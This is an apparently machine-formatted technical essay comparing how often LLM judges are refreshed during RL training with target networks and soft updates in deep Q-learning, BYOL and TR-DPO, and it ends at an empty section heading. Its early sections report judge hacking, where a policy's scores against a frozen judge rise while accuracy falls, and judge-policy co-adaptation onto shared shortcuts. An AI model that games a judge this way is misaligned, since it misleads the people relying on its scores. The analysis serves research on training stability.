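# Target networks and periodic refresh schedules as a precedent for updating model judges

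## Frozen, co-trained and refreshed judges

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of another model. Developers use judges to provide rewards in training, mostly for tasks where a program can't check the answer. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers, the judge scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the policy learns from these scores, the judge's errors affect what it learns.

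Since the policy changes with every update, a developer has to decide whether and how often to update the judge. Its weights can stay frozen, change as often as the policy's (co-trained), or stay fixed for a while and then change (refreshed). Developers commonly handle a related problem in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, by using target networks, copies that lag behind the network in training. A refreshed judge looks a lot like a target network, so target networks are a natural precedent.

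### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard loop, in which the policy generates answers to prompts from a training set, a reward model scores them, and the optimiser takes gradient steps based on the scores, often over thousands of batches or more. A round is one cycle of generating, judging and updating, and can include many gradient steps.

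A reward model is the older kind of judge. It is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. It learns from preference pairs: two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The usual training objective is the Bradley–Terry loss, which for one pair is

loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

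The σ term is the probability that the chosen answer wins the comparison. If the two scores are equal, that probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and rises to 1.31 if it trails by one point. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

A generative judge, or LLM-as-a-judge, is an ordinary language model with no extra layer. Its input contains instructions on how to judge, a prompt and one or more answers, and it writes out a verdict. Developers can use an existing model as is or train one to judge. Lambert notes that generative judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on benchmarks of judging.

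Two algorithms for updating the policy come up repeatedly in work on judges. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If the judge starts scoring every answer higher by the same amount, the change therefore has no effect on the policy, but a change in the order of the answers or their relative spacing does.

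Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a numerical reward. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities a fixed reference model assigns them.

With DPO, the judge decides which answer counts as chosen. In each round of *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), the policy writes four answers to each training question, and a judge that cannot see the correct answer scores them. The procedure then pairs an answer that scored at least 0.5 with one that scored less, and DPO updates the policy on the pairs. A run consists of two rounds.

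Both algorithms usually restrain how far the policy moves from the starting model, and the standard measure of that distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over answers the policy produces, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the answer and the starting model's. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away. Training can subtract the divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward; a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. In DPO, the reference model provides this restraint.

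### Three regimes

A frozen judge keeps the same weights for the whole run, which gives the model being trained a stable target. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a chemistry model against a second model that works in the reverse direction and acts as the judge. It freezes the judge because a shifting reward makes it harder to tell which behaviour earned the score. Freezing also serves as an experimental control, since improvements cannot come from changes in the judge. The paper lists slowly averaged or alternating updates as future work.

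The risk is judge hacking, in which the policy's scores rise while true quality does not. In one setting in Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a frozen judge's acceptance rate rose from 57 to 91 percent while the policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 25 percent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to optimisation moving the policy's answers away from the judge's training examples, towards answers that the judge scores least reliably.

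A frozen judge can also limit how much the policy improves, even without any hacking. Suppose the policy improves until the judge gives all its answers to a prompt the same score. Under GRPO, every advantage is then zero because each score equals the group mean, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt even if some of the answers are better. *DeepSeekMath* argues for retraining on the more general grounds that an old reward model may no longer be sufficient to supervise the current policy.

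A co-trained judge is updated as often as the policy, so it never lags many updates behind. The danger is judge drift, where the judge's standards move away from true quality. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, measured drift exactly in a toy world where the possible outputs are the 4,096 sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight, each with a known true quality. When the judge was updated after every policy update, the rank correlation between its scores and true quality ended at 0.45, compared with 0.72 for a frozen judge. The co-trained judge's scores for the policy kept rising well after true quality had stopped improving.

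Scores rise during training in both drift and hacking, so the scores alone don't show which is happening. In hacking, the policy exploits flaws in the judge's fixed standards, while in drift the standards themselves change. Telling them apart requires testing the judge on a set of items with trusted labels.

Drift can also be abrupt. *Prism* (2026), which trains a model that handles both text and images, compared a frozen judge with one trained jointly with the policy under the same set-up. The frozen-judge run completed all 38 updates. The joint run had high pass rates partway through but ended after 34 updates, and 70.6 percent of its final outputs contained no image, compared with none in the frozen-judge run. This is one comparison in an unusual system, so it shows that collapse can happen but provides little evidence of how often.

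Co-training does not always erode a judge's general skill. In *J-Zero* (2026), the judge adapts to the latest policy at every iteration, and its average accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of preference judgments, rose from 92.61 to 93.95 percent over the run, mostly on the hard comparisons. This is decent evidence that the judge kept its general skill, but weaker evidence about hacking, because the benchmark's answers are fixed and do not come from a policy trained to score well with this judge.

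A refreshed judge is updated after a set number of policy steps or rounds, called the refresh interval, and stays fixed between updates. This regime carries some of each risk: the policy can exploit the judge's errors between updates, and the judge's standards can shift at each update. The hope is that the interval can be both short enough to limit the hacking and long enough to limit the drift.

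Whether a judge is co-trained or refreshed depends on whether its update interval is counted in rounds or gradient steps. For example, a judge that changes once per round of 50 gradient steps is co-trained by the first count and refreshed by the second. Published descriptions often give only one of the two counts, but comparing intervals across papers requires both.

### Copying the policy and retraining the judge

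"Updating the judge" can mean two quite different operations.

A self-judge is a model that both writes the answers and, with different instructions, scores them. Updating the judge means copying the policy's current weights into it. *What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) sets up two variants, a fixed judge that uses the frozen starting model and a moving judge that always uses the policy's current weights. Stranges and Yang hypothesized that the moving judge would be less stable, because any improvement or regression in the policy also alters the feedback. *RLSR* (2025) also uses one model in both roles but, in most of its experiments, never updates the copy that judges.

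Copying the policy into the judge adds no outside information about which answers are good, unless the policy was also learning from another source, such as problems with checked solutions. Otherwise, everything in the new judge's weights comes from the old weights and the rewards that earlier judges gave. The copy may still judge better if practice at writing answers also helps it recognise good ones.

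The other operation continues training a separate judge on recent answers, using new preference or correctness labels. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* trains the reward model on samples from the current policy, and 10 percent of the mix is historical data so that the model keeps what it learned earlier. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studied the same step without a policy in the loop, by taking a judge trained on weaker models' answers and training it further on answers from stronger ones. On the stronger answers, the updated judge achieved most of the improvement that a judge trained on them from scratch would have. On the older, weaker answers, it also stayed closer to its predecessor than the from-scratch judge did, which matters if scores must remain comparable during a run.

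Whether retraining a judge adds outside information depends on where the labels come from. Human preferences, unit tests and known answers all add some. Labels from a stronger model add that model's opinions and mistakes, while labels from the judge itself add nothing. Wang and colleagues warn that when judge and policy adapt to each other without external grounding, they can settle on shared shortcuts. In Sarr's toy world, ordinary judge updates use the policy's own outputs, while a separate, optional correction step uses a small held-out set with true quality labels.

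A developer can choose how to update a judge independently of how often to update it. The developer can copy weights every step or every thousand steps, and can buy fresh labels as often as the budget allows.

### One hundred steps under each schedule

In a run of 100 policy steps, the judge could stay fixed, be updated after every step, or be updated after every 20 steps. The judge's age when it scores is the number of policy steps completed since its last update. Each run starts with a new judge of age zero, and an update after step 100 is not counted because no scoring follows it.

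| Judge updated | Versions used | Changes of judge | Average age | Greatest age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1 | 0 | 49.5 | 99 |
| Every 20 steps | 5 | 4 | 9.5 | 19 |
| Every step | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 |

If the run divides evenly into intervals, refreshing the judge every k steps gives it an average age of (k − 1)/2 steps. Halving the interval roughly halves the average age and doubles the number of judge versions.

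Suppose the judge overrates answers that end on a confident summary, and by the end of step 30 the policy writes them on most prompts. The frozen judge rewards the habit for the remaining 70 steps. If the judge is retrained on accurate labels every 20 steps, the first chance to correct the error comes after step 40, so the bad reward lasts at least ten more steps. Retraining after every step could correct it almost at once, but would require many more labels. At 500 labelled pairs per update, 99 updates need 49,500 pairs, while the four updates of the 20-step schedule need 2,000.

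Refreshing a self-judge may not make it more accurate. The copy made after step 40 comes from a policy that was rewarded for confident summaries over the previous ten steps, so it may rate them as highly as the old judge did, or higher. Its age still resets to zero, because age measures the judge's lag behind the policy, not its accuracy. A refresh schedule controls only the lag.

Refreshing the judge every 20 steps cuts its average age to about a fifth of the frozen judge's, with only four changes of standard compared with the co-trained judge's 99. These favorable figures don't guarantee good training results. A policy might need only a few steps to find a new judge's weak spots, and four bad updates could do as much damage as 99 small ones. Experiments are needed to test whether a refresh every few rounds keeps both the stable target of a frozen judge and the up-to-date supervision of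 a co-trained one.

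## The frozen target network in deep Q-learning

A target network supplies the values that training pushes the current network towards, and it stays fixed for a while as the current network changes. The technique became standard after Google DeepMind used it in the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues tested DQN on 49 games in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75 percent of a professional human tester's score on 29.

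### Q-values and the Bellman target

Q-learning trains an agent to estimate the Q-value Q(s, a), which is the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less in this total. A reward t steps away has a weight of γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. DQN used 0.99, so a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now. An agent with accurate Q-values can play well by always choosing the action with the highest Q-value.

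Nobody knows the true Q-values in advance, so the training data has no labels for them. Q-learning builds its own labels from the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the training target is

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. If the game ends at that step, the target is just r. Training reduces the squared difference between the target and Q(s, a). With a reward of 1 and an estimate of 20 for the best next action, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8, so a current estimate of 18 is 2.8 too low.

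Correcting one estimate with another is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step without waiting for the game to end, and information about rewards gradually spreads back to the states that lead to them.

This works well if the estimates are stored in a table with a separate entry for each state and action. In a neural network, changing the weights to raise Q(s, a) also changes the estimates for similar states, and s′ is usually very similar to s because consecutive screens differ by only a few pixels. The target therefore moves whenever the network learns, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes such a network as "chasing its own tail".

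The problem appears even in a model with a single weight w. Suppose the model estimates the value of one screen as w and the value of the next as 2w. There are no rewards, so the correct value of both screens is zero. The discount factor is 0.6, and the training data contains only the move from the first screen to the second. At w = 1, the estimate is 1 and the target is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves w a tenth of the way to the target, to 1.02. But this also raises the target to 1.224, so the gap grows from 0.2 to 0.204. Every further step widens the gap by another 2 percent, and w grows without limit.

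If a frozen copy of w supplies the target, the target stays at 1.2 while w approaches it. Until w is copied again, training is an ordinary regression problem with fixed labels.

### The DQN algorithm

DQN adds the target network and experience replay to Q-learning. Experience replay stores past steps and trains the agent on random samples of them. Without it, consecutive training examples would be nearly identical screens, and the agent's latest behavior would determine the data it trained on next.

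The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value or, with probability ε, a random one. Over the first million frames, ε falls from 1 to 0.1.
2. It stores the state, action, reward and next state in the replay memory, which holds the most recent million frames.
3. It draws a random batch of 32 stored steps.
4. For each of them, it computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′) with the lagging weights.
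5. It takes a gradient step that moves the current weights' estimates towards these targets. The lagging weights don't change.
6. After every C updates, it copies the current weights into the target network.

Mnih and colleagues attribute the benefit to a delay. An update that raises the estimate for one state often raises the estimates for the next state too, which raises the target. Computing the targets with older weights delays the update's effect on them, which makes oscillation and divergence less likely.

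DQN set C, the interval between copies to the target network, to 10,000. This value came from an informal search on five games, not a systematic grid search, so it worked but may not be the best. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which refined DQN, also used 10,000 steps between copies, in runs of 50 million steps, or 5,000 copies per run. It updated the network only once every four steps, though, so each copy served for 2,500 gradient updates if the 10,000 steps are moves in the game, or 10,000 if they are gradient updates.

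### Which component mattered more

Mnih and colleagues also trained versions of DQN without replay, without the target network and without either, on five games. These runs lasted 10 million frames, compared with 50 million in the main experiment. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, and Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games*, both reproduce the scores, with differences of one point in a few places. Brunskill's figures are:

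| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay mattered more than the target network in four of the five games. On Breakout, replay alone raised the score about 80-fold, while the target network alone roughly tripled it. The exception was Seaquest, where the target network raised the score more than replay did, both when each was used alone and when each was added to the other.

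The target network still helped in all five games. Adding it to replay raised the score by 21 percent on Enduro, about 32 percent on Breakout and Space Invaders, 82 percent on River Raid and 252 percent on Seaquest. Five games are too few to show why the gain varied so much.

Brunskill also lists scores for a linear model. With neither component, the deep network scored lower than the linear model on three games and about the same on the other two.

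Freezing the target network usually improved DQN less than changing its training data did, which complicates using DQN as a precedent for updating model judges.

### Three linear examples

Whether freezing helps depends on the problem, and in linear models we can calculate exactly when it does. The three examples below are calculations, not published experiments.

*A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) gives the update for a linear model with a target network. With rewards left out, it has the form

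w ← w − α(Hw − Cw̄),

where w is the current weights, w̄ the lagging copy and α the step size. H is the curvature, which sets how strongly each step pulls the weights towards the solution for the present targets. C is the coupling, which sets how much the targets depend on the lagging weights. Without rewards the correct answer is w = 0, so the size of w is the error. The two-screen model has a curvature of 1 and a coupling of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

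*TD Convergence* (2023) analyses this kind of learning as a series of minimisation problems, each with a different function to minimise. It identifies two forces that mainly determine whether the learning converges, and these can be pictured simply as curvature and coupling.

At one extreme, the algorithm copies the weights at every step, and the update becomes w ← w − α(H − C)w. For small steps, this converges if the eigenvalues of H − C (the factors by which the matrix stretches its characteristic directions) all have positive real parts. At the other extreme, the algorithm solves each fitting problem completely before copying, so every copy replaces w̄ with H⁻¹Cw̄. This converges if the eigenvalues of H⁻¹C are all smaller than 1 in absolute value. Neither condition implies the other, so freezing can make a divergent process converge or a convergent one diverge.

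#### Freezing cures the divergence

Take two weights, with

H = diag(1, 0.1) and C = [[2, 4], [−0.1, −0.2]].

If the algorithm copies the weights to the target network at every step, the relevant matrix is H − C = [[−1, −4], [0.1, 0.3]]. Its eigenvalues, −0.2 and −0.5, are both negative, so the error grows.

If the algorithm solves fully between copies, each copy multiplies the error by H⁻¹C = [[2, 4], [−1, −2]]. The square of this matrix is zero, so two copies remove the error from any starting point. From (1, 1), the first copy gives (6, −3) and the second gives (0, 0). Because the error is much larger after the first copy, someone who checked progress then would probably have stopped the run.

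Without freezing, training fails because the two weights learn at different speeds. The second weight has a tenth of the curvature of the first. Given enough time, it moves to a value that cancels the first weight's growth, but when the targets move at every step, it changes too slowly to do so. Multiplying the second row of both matrices by ten would even out the speeds. H − C would then be [[−1, −4], [1, 3]], with both eigenvalues equal to 1, and small steps would converge without freezing.

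Solving each problem fully isn't necessary either. With a step size of 0.1, the process converges if there are at least 69 steps between copies. With 69 steps, the error shrinks by less than 0.1 percent per copy on average. With 300, it falls to about a third of its previous value with each copy.

#### Freezing only delays the divergence

The two-screen model has one weight, a curvature of 1 and a coupling of 1.2. With a step size of 0.1 and k steps between copies, each copy multiplies the error by

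1.2 − 0.2 × 0.9^k.

This factor is 1.02 for k = 1 and approaches 1.2 as k grows. It is above 1 for every k, so no interval makes the process converge. A longer interval only reduces the number of multiplications in the same number of steps.

| Steps between copies | Growth in error after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.2 times | 400 million times |
| 10 | 3.4 times | 208,000 times |
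| 100 | 1.2 times | 6.2 times |

Over 100 steps, the longest interval appears to work, since a 20 percent growth in error could easily be mistaken for noise. After 10,000 steps on the same schedule, the error would have grown by a factor of about 83 million. A test that covers only a few copies to the target network can't show whether the interval stops the error from growing or only slows it.

#### Freezing causes the divergence

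Now change the coupling to −1.5. This could happen if the estimate for the second screen were −2w and the discount factor 0.75, so that raising one estimate lowers the other. Each copy then multiplies the error by

2.5 × 0.9^k − 1.5.

Copying at every step gives a factor of 0.75, so the error shrinks quickly. The moving target helps here because it approaches zero from the other side as w falls towards zero.

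Freezing the target for a few steps reduces the error even faster. With five steps between copies the factor is about −0.02, so a single copy removes nearly all of the error, whereas copying at every step would leave 24 percent of it after five steps. With longer intervals, the weight overshoots. At 15 steps the factor is −0.985, so the error alternates in sign and barely shrinks. At 16 steps it is −1.037 and the process diverges, though the behaviour at five steps gives no indication of where this limit lies.

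### What the convergence theory guarantees

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the combination in which these divergences occur the "deadly triad". It consists of bootstrapping, function approximation (using a model with shared weights instead of a table) and off-policy learning (training on data from behaviour other than the behaviour the agent is learning to evaluate).

The two-screen model has all three. Its data contains the move into the second screen but never what happens afterwards. Suppose the game ends there with no reward, and the data includes both moves equally often, as it would if the agent simply played the game. The average curvature is 2.5 and the coupling is 0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the error shrinks for every interval between copies, so better data fixes a problem that no refresh schedule could.

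*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that each part of the triad is a matter of degree, which may help explain why DQN works. For example, a target can include several real rewards before adding an estimate of the rest. With γ = 0.99, using five rewards instead of one lowers the estimate's weight from 0.99 to 0.95. Changing the network's capacity or how replay samples its data adjusts the other two parts.

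#### Guarantees for on-policy data

Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, proved convergence for several kinds of target update, including periodic copying and a version that moves the target a little at each step. Their proofs cover linear models that evaluate a fixed policy on data generated by that policy, where ordinary temporal-difference learning also converges without a target network. They show that a lagging target doesn't prevent convergence in this setting, but don't explain why it stabilizes learning that would otherwise diverge.

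Under their bound for periodic copying, the expected error after T copies is at most the initial error multiplied by γ^T, plus a term for imperfect fitting between copies that weights recent errors more heavily than old ones. With γ = 0.99, the first term takes 69 copies to halve, no matter how many steps each interval contains. Fitting errors of a constant size can add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100, times the contribution of a single error. A longer interval reduces the fitting error but allows fewer copies in the same run.

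In a simulation with ten states, copying every 40 steps ended with lower error and lower variance than standard learning with its best-tuned step size. However, when Lee and He reused the same step sizes in every cycle, the error sometimes fluctuated unstably, and they had to shrink the step sizes slightly from one cycle to the next.

#### Guarantees for off-policy data

*Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization* (2022) proves that in the linear case, a long enough interval guarantees convergence if the eigenvalues of H⁻¹C, which depend on the model and the data, are all below 1 in absolute value. The two-weight example meets this condition, but the couplings of 1.2 and −1.5 do not.

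Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, extended the analysis to nonlinear models and a finite number of steps, k, between copies. Their main conclusion is that target networks help with poor conditioning, in which learning is much faster in some directions than in others. This is roughly the problem in the two-weight example. They treat k as a setting to tune along with the step size. If full fitting would shrink the error at each copy, and the step size is small enough, some finite k makes training converge even where updating the target at every step diverges.

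The required k depends strongly on the curvature. In one of their illustrations, full fitting multiplies the error by 0.85, a single ordinary update can multiply it by up to 1.5, and the step size is 0.1. By their formula, 28 or more steps between copies are sufficient if the smallest curvature is 1, and 275 or more if it is 0.1, though shorter intervals might also work. The bound can be quite conservative because it uses the most a matrix can stretch any vector. In the two-weight example, H⁻¹C can stretch a vector by a factor of five, so the bound gives no guarantee, even though the process reaches zero in two copies.

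Fellows and colleagues tested the prediction on Baird's counterexample, a small problem designed to make off-policy learning diverge. All rewards are zero, and the model can represent the correct answer exactly. With a step size of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, learning diverged when they updated the target network every 1, 5 or 10 steps, though more slowly at the longer intervals. It converged at intervals of 500 steps or more. This is probably the clearest published case of a long update interval preventing divergence, and it shows that a modest delay may not be enough.

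In this analysis, the target network does not improve long-run stability if the step size shrinks towards zero over training, as classical convergence proofs require. The weights move less and less in the fixed number of steps between refreshes, so the lagging copy ends up almost identical to the current weights. With a constant step size, the error falls geometrically, but noise in the updates keeps the weights some distance from the solution.

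#### When a longer interval is not enough

For problems where full fitting itself diverges, such as the one with a coupling of 1.2, Fellows and colleagues propose a penalty that is zero whenever the current and lagging weights are equal, so it does not change the solution. They argue that suitable settings can always make full fitting stable.

The two-screen model seems to be an exception. Let h be the curvature after adding such a penalty. The coupling must still exceed h by 0.2, because the penalty vanishes when the weights coincide. Each full fit therefore multiplies the error by (h + 0.2)/h, which is above 1 for every positive h. A sufficiently negative h would meet the stability condition, but gradient descent could not then solve the fitting problem. So the penalty can slow the divergence in this model but can't stop it.

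Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, combined a target network with ridge regularisation, which pulls the weights towards zero, and with limits on how far the target weights can go. They proved convergence for several off-policy linear algorithms that otherwise diverge, including a form of Q-learning. Because the penalty changes the solution, the algorithms converge to the solution of the regularised problem rather than the original one.

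That solution can be far from the original one. A ridge penalty of 0.3 raises the curvature of the two-screen model to 1.3, just above the coupling of 1.2, and learning converges. If the move to the second screen gives a reward of 1, the weight at which the estimate equals its target is −5 without the penalty, but learning settles at 10 with it. The true value of the first screen is 1. The target network addresses only the stability of learning, not the accuracy of the solution.

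Two other works reach a similar view. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) shows that Q-learning with a target network converges in Baird's example, then gives another problem where the target network alone fails. It fixes this by truncating the estimates to a fixed range. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers using target networks to infer people's rewards from recorded choices, and concludes that they stabilise the path of the updates but do not change where it ends.

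### Learning without a target network

If the underlying problem is the coupling between a state's estimate and its target, a developer could reduce that coupling directly. Some newer methods do this by normalising the network's activations, which keeps their scale under control, and drop the target network.

CrossQ replaces the target network with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's activity using the statistics of each training batch. In tests on simulated robot control, it matched or beat the data efficiency of methods that took 20 gradient updates per step in the environment, while taking only one. PQN removes both the target network and the replay memory. It uses layer normalisation, which rescales the activity for each input separately, and collects data from many copies of the game at once. On Atari, it was competitive with much more complicated methods and trained up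 to 50 times faster than DQN.

The two-screen model suggests why this works. Its estimates diverge because the second screen's feature, 2, is twice the size of the first screen's. If normalisation made both features equal to 1, the coupling would fall from 1.2 to the discount factor, 0.6. That is below the curvature of 1, so copying at every step would converge. This argument holds for a single transition, but normalised features could still produce instability with many transitions and badly mismatched data.

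CrossQ and PQN are good evidence that deep Q-learning doesn't need a frozen target, but weaker evidence about what replaces it, because both methods change several things at once. PQN, for example, also gets varied data from parallel games, which partly replace the replay used in DQN.

Target networks remain in use, and researchers are still working on the problems caused by their lag. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested DQN on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Raising the refresh interval from 1,000 to 10,000 steps cut the average normalised score over training by 23 percent, from 0.292 to 0.226. The paper's method keeps the target network but favours training examples on which the lagging and current networks are better aligned. It scored 0.420 at the short interval and 0.411 at the long one. Most of the damage from a stale target may therefore come from examples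 where it disagrees with the current network, and choosing examples more carefully could make the interval matter much less.

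## Soft updates and moving reference models

Copying the weights every few thousand steps, as DQN does, changes all the training targets at once. A soft update spreads out the change by moving the lagging weights a small fraction of the way towards the current weights after every step:

θ′ ← ηθ′ + (1 − η)θ,

where θ is the current weights, θ′ the lagging ones and η a number between 0 and 1, usually close to 1. This makes θ′ an exponential moving average (EMA) of the current weights, in which recent versions count most.

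Soft updates come from DDPG, an algorithm for controlling simulated robots and vehicles, which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*. DDPG has one network that chooses actions and another that estimates their value, and it keeps a lagging copy of each. With η = 0.999, each step closes 0.1 percent of the gap between a copy and its original. The lag may slow learning, because new value estimates take longer to reach the targets, but Lillicrap and colleagues found that the extra stability greatly outweighed this.

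Their scores suggest that target networks mainly made training more reliable. On 26 of 27 tasks, DDPG's average over five runs beat that of a similar algorithm without target networks. Scores were scaled so that random actions score 0 and a planner with full knowledge of the physics scores 1. On one running task, DDPG averaged 1.31 and the other algorithm averaged −0.03. But the best single run without target networks scored 1.41, so the other four must have averaged about −0.4.

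### Converting between soft and hard updates

If the current weights stopped changing, soft updates would halve the gap between the target and current weights about every ln 2/(1 − η) steps. This half-life is easier to interpret than η, since η values of 0.99 and 0.999 look similar but differ tenfold in lag.

We can compare a soft update with a hard copy by matching their mean ages. The versions in the moving average have a mean age of about 1/(1 − η) steps, while a hard copy made every C steps has a mean age of about C/2 steps. The two are equal when η = 1 − 2/C.

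| η | Half-life in steps | Hard-copy interval with the same average age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 69 | 200 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 2,000 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 20,000 |

By this measure, DQN's interval of 10,000 corresponds to η = 0.9998, a lag about five times as long as DDPG's.

A soft update with η = 0.99 only roughly matches a hard copy every 200 steps. The hard copy is never more than 200 steps old, but about 13 percent of the moving average comes from versions older than that. In the two-screen model, neither soft updates nor hard copies at any interval prevent divergence, but the error grows at different rates. Over 1,000 steps, it grows about sevenfold with the soft update and only 2.5-fold with a hard copy every 200 steps. A hard copy about every 100 steps comes close to the soft update's result.

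### Both extremes fail in image learning

The clearest comparison of update speeds comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) trained an image network without labels. Their method, BYOL, makes two altered versions of each picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The current network sees one version and learns to predict a lagging network's output for the other. A small extra module, the predictor, makes the prediction.

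To measure what the network had learned, Grill and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on its outputs and tested it on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Lagging network | Starting η | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never updated | 1 | 18.8% |
| Moving average | 0.999 | 69.8% |
| Moving average | 0.99 | 72.5% |
| Moving average | 0.9 | 68.4% |
| Updated instantly | 0 | 0.3% |

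For the three moving averages, η rose gradually to 1 during training, so the lagging network was almost frozen by the end.

When the target was never updated, training was stable, but the network could only learn to predict the outputs of a random network. It still did much better than the random network, whose outputs gave an accuracy of 1.4 percent. Learning from a poor target had produced a better network, but this improvement can be repeated only if the better network is used to update the target.

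With instant updates, the network probably learned to give the same output for every picture. This makes every prediction perfect, but the outputs contain no information about the pictures.

Accuracy varied by only about four points between η = 0.9 and η = 0.999, a hundredfold range of lags, so in this case a developer would only have needed to avoid the extremes. However, the frozen target was a random network, whereas a frozen judge is usually a capable model from the start. These figures therefore probably overstate the harm from freezing a judge.

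The lag was also neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Accuracy fell to 0.2 percent when Grill and colleagues kept the lagging network but removed the predictor, and reached 66.5 percent when they removed the lagging network and raised the predictor's learning rate. They suggest that the lagging network helps by giving the predictor time to keep up.

### Moving the reference policy

Several projects have applied the same idea to language models, but mostly to the KL penalty's reference policy, which is usually the fixed starting model. If the reference follows the policy instead, the penalty limits how far the policy moves from recent versions of itself, but its total distance from the starting model can keep growing.

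#### TR-DPO

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of update with DPO and two related methods. They call the DPO version TR-DPO, where TR stands for "trust region".

Their reasoning starts from how DPO weights its training pairs. Let m be the amount by which the policy has increased the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the reference. DPO weights the pair's gradient by σ(−βm), which is 0.5 at the start of training. With β = 0.05, the weight falls to 0.12 by the time m reaches 40.

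During DPO training, the probabilities of both answers often fall, and the lost probability goes to answers not in the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that this shift becomes hard to reverse once the gradient weights are small. Copying the policy into the reference resets m to zero and the gradient weight to 0.5.

At large distances from the starting model, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher than ordinary DPO's at the same distance. But the best interval between copies differed greatly between two sets of experiments. One trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on dialogue data, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of ordinary DPO. The other trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on general instructions and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where ordinary DPO scored 18.2 percent. The numbers of copies below follow from the dataset sizes and a batch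 size of 128.

| Steps between copies | Pythia: copies in the run | Pythia: wins minus losses against DPO | Llama 3: copies in the run | Llama 3: win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | – | – | 29 | 26.4% |
| 32 | – | – | 14 | 27.7% |
| 64 | 19 | −21.4 points | 7 | 24.3% |
| 128 | 9 | −0.2 | 3 | 21.7% |
| 256 | 4 | +6.0 | 1 | 20.3% |
| 512 | 2 | +7.6 | – | – |
| 1,024 | 1 | +8.2 | – | – |

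On Pythia, longer intervals did better, and an interval of 64 did clearly worse than ordinary DPO. On Llama 3, the best interval was 32. The experiments differed in model, data and evaluation, so we can't tell from them why the best interval differed, but a developer can't expect an interval from one project to work in another.

Average age does not predict the results either. The best soft setting for Pythia on dialogue data was around η = 0.4, which gives an average age of less than one step. Hard updates with the same average age would copy the weights every two or three steps, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found training unstable at intervals below 16.

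One of the paper's headline results is also weaker evidence for refreshing than it looks. On a summarisation task, a larger Pythia model with a refresh interval of 512 steps won 49.4 percent of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 41.0 percent. But the run lasted only about 573 steps, so the reference model was refreshed just once, about 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate was already low. That seems too late to explain much of the eight-point margin, some of which could be noise with 500 comparisons.

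#### Resets in long reinforcement-learning runs

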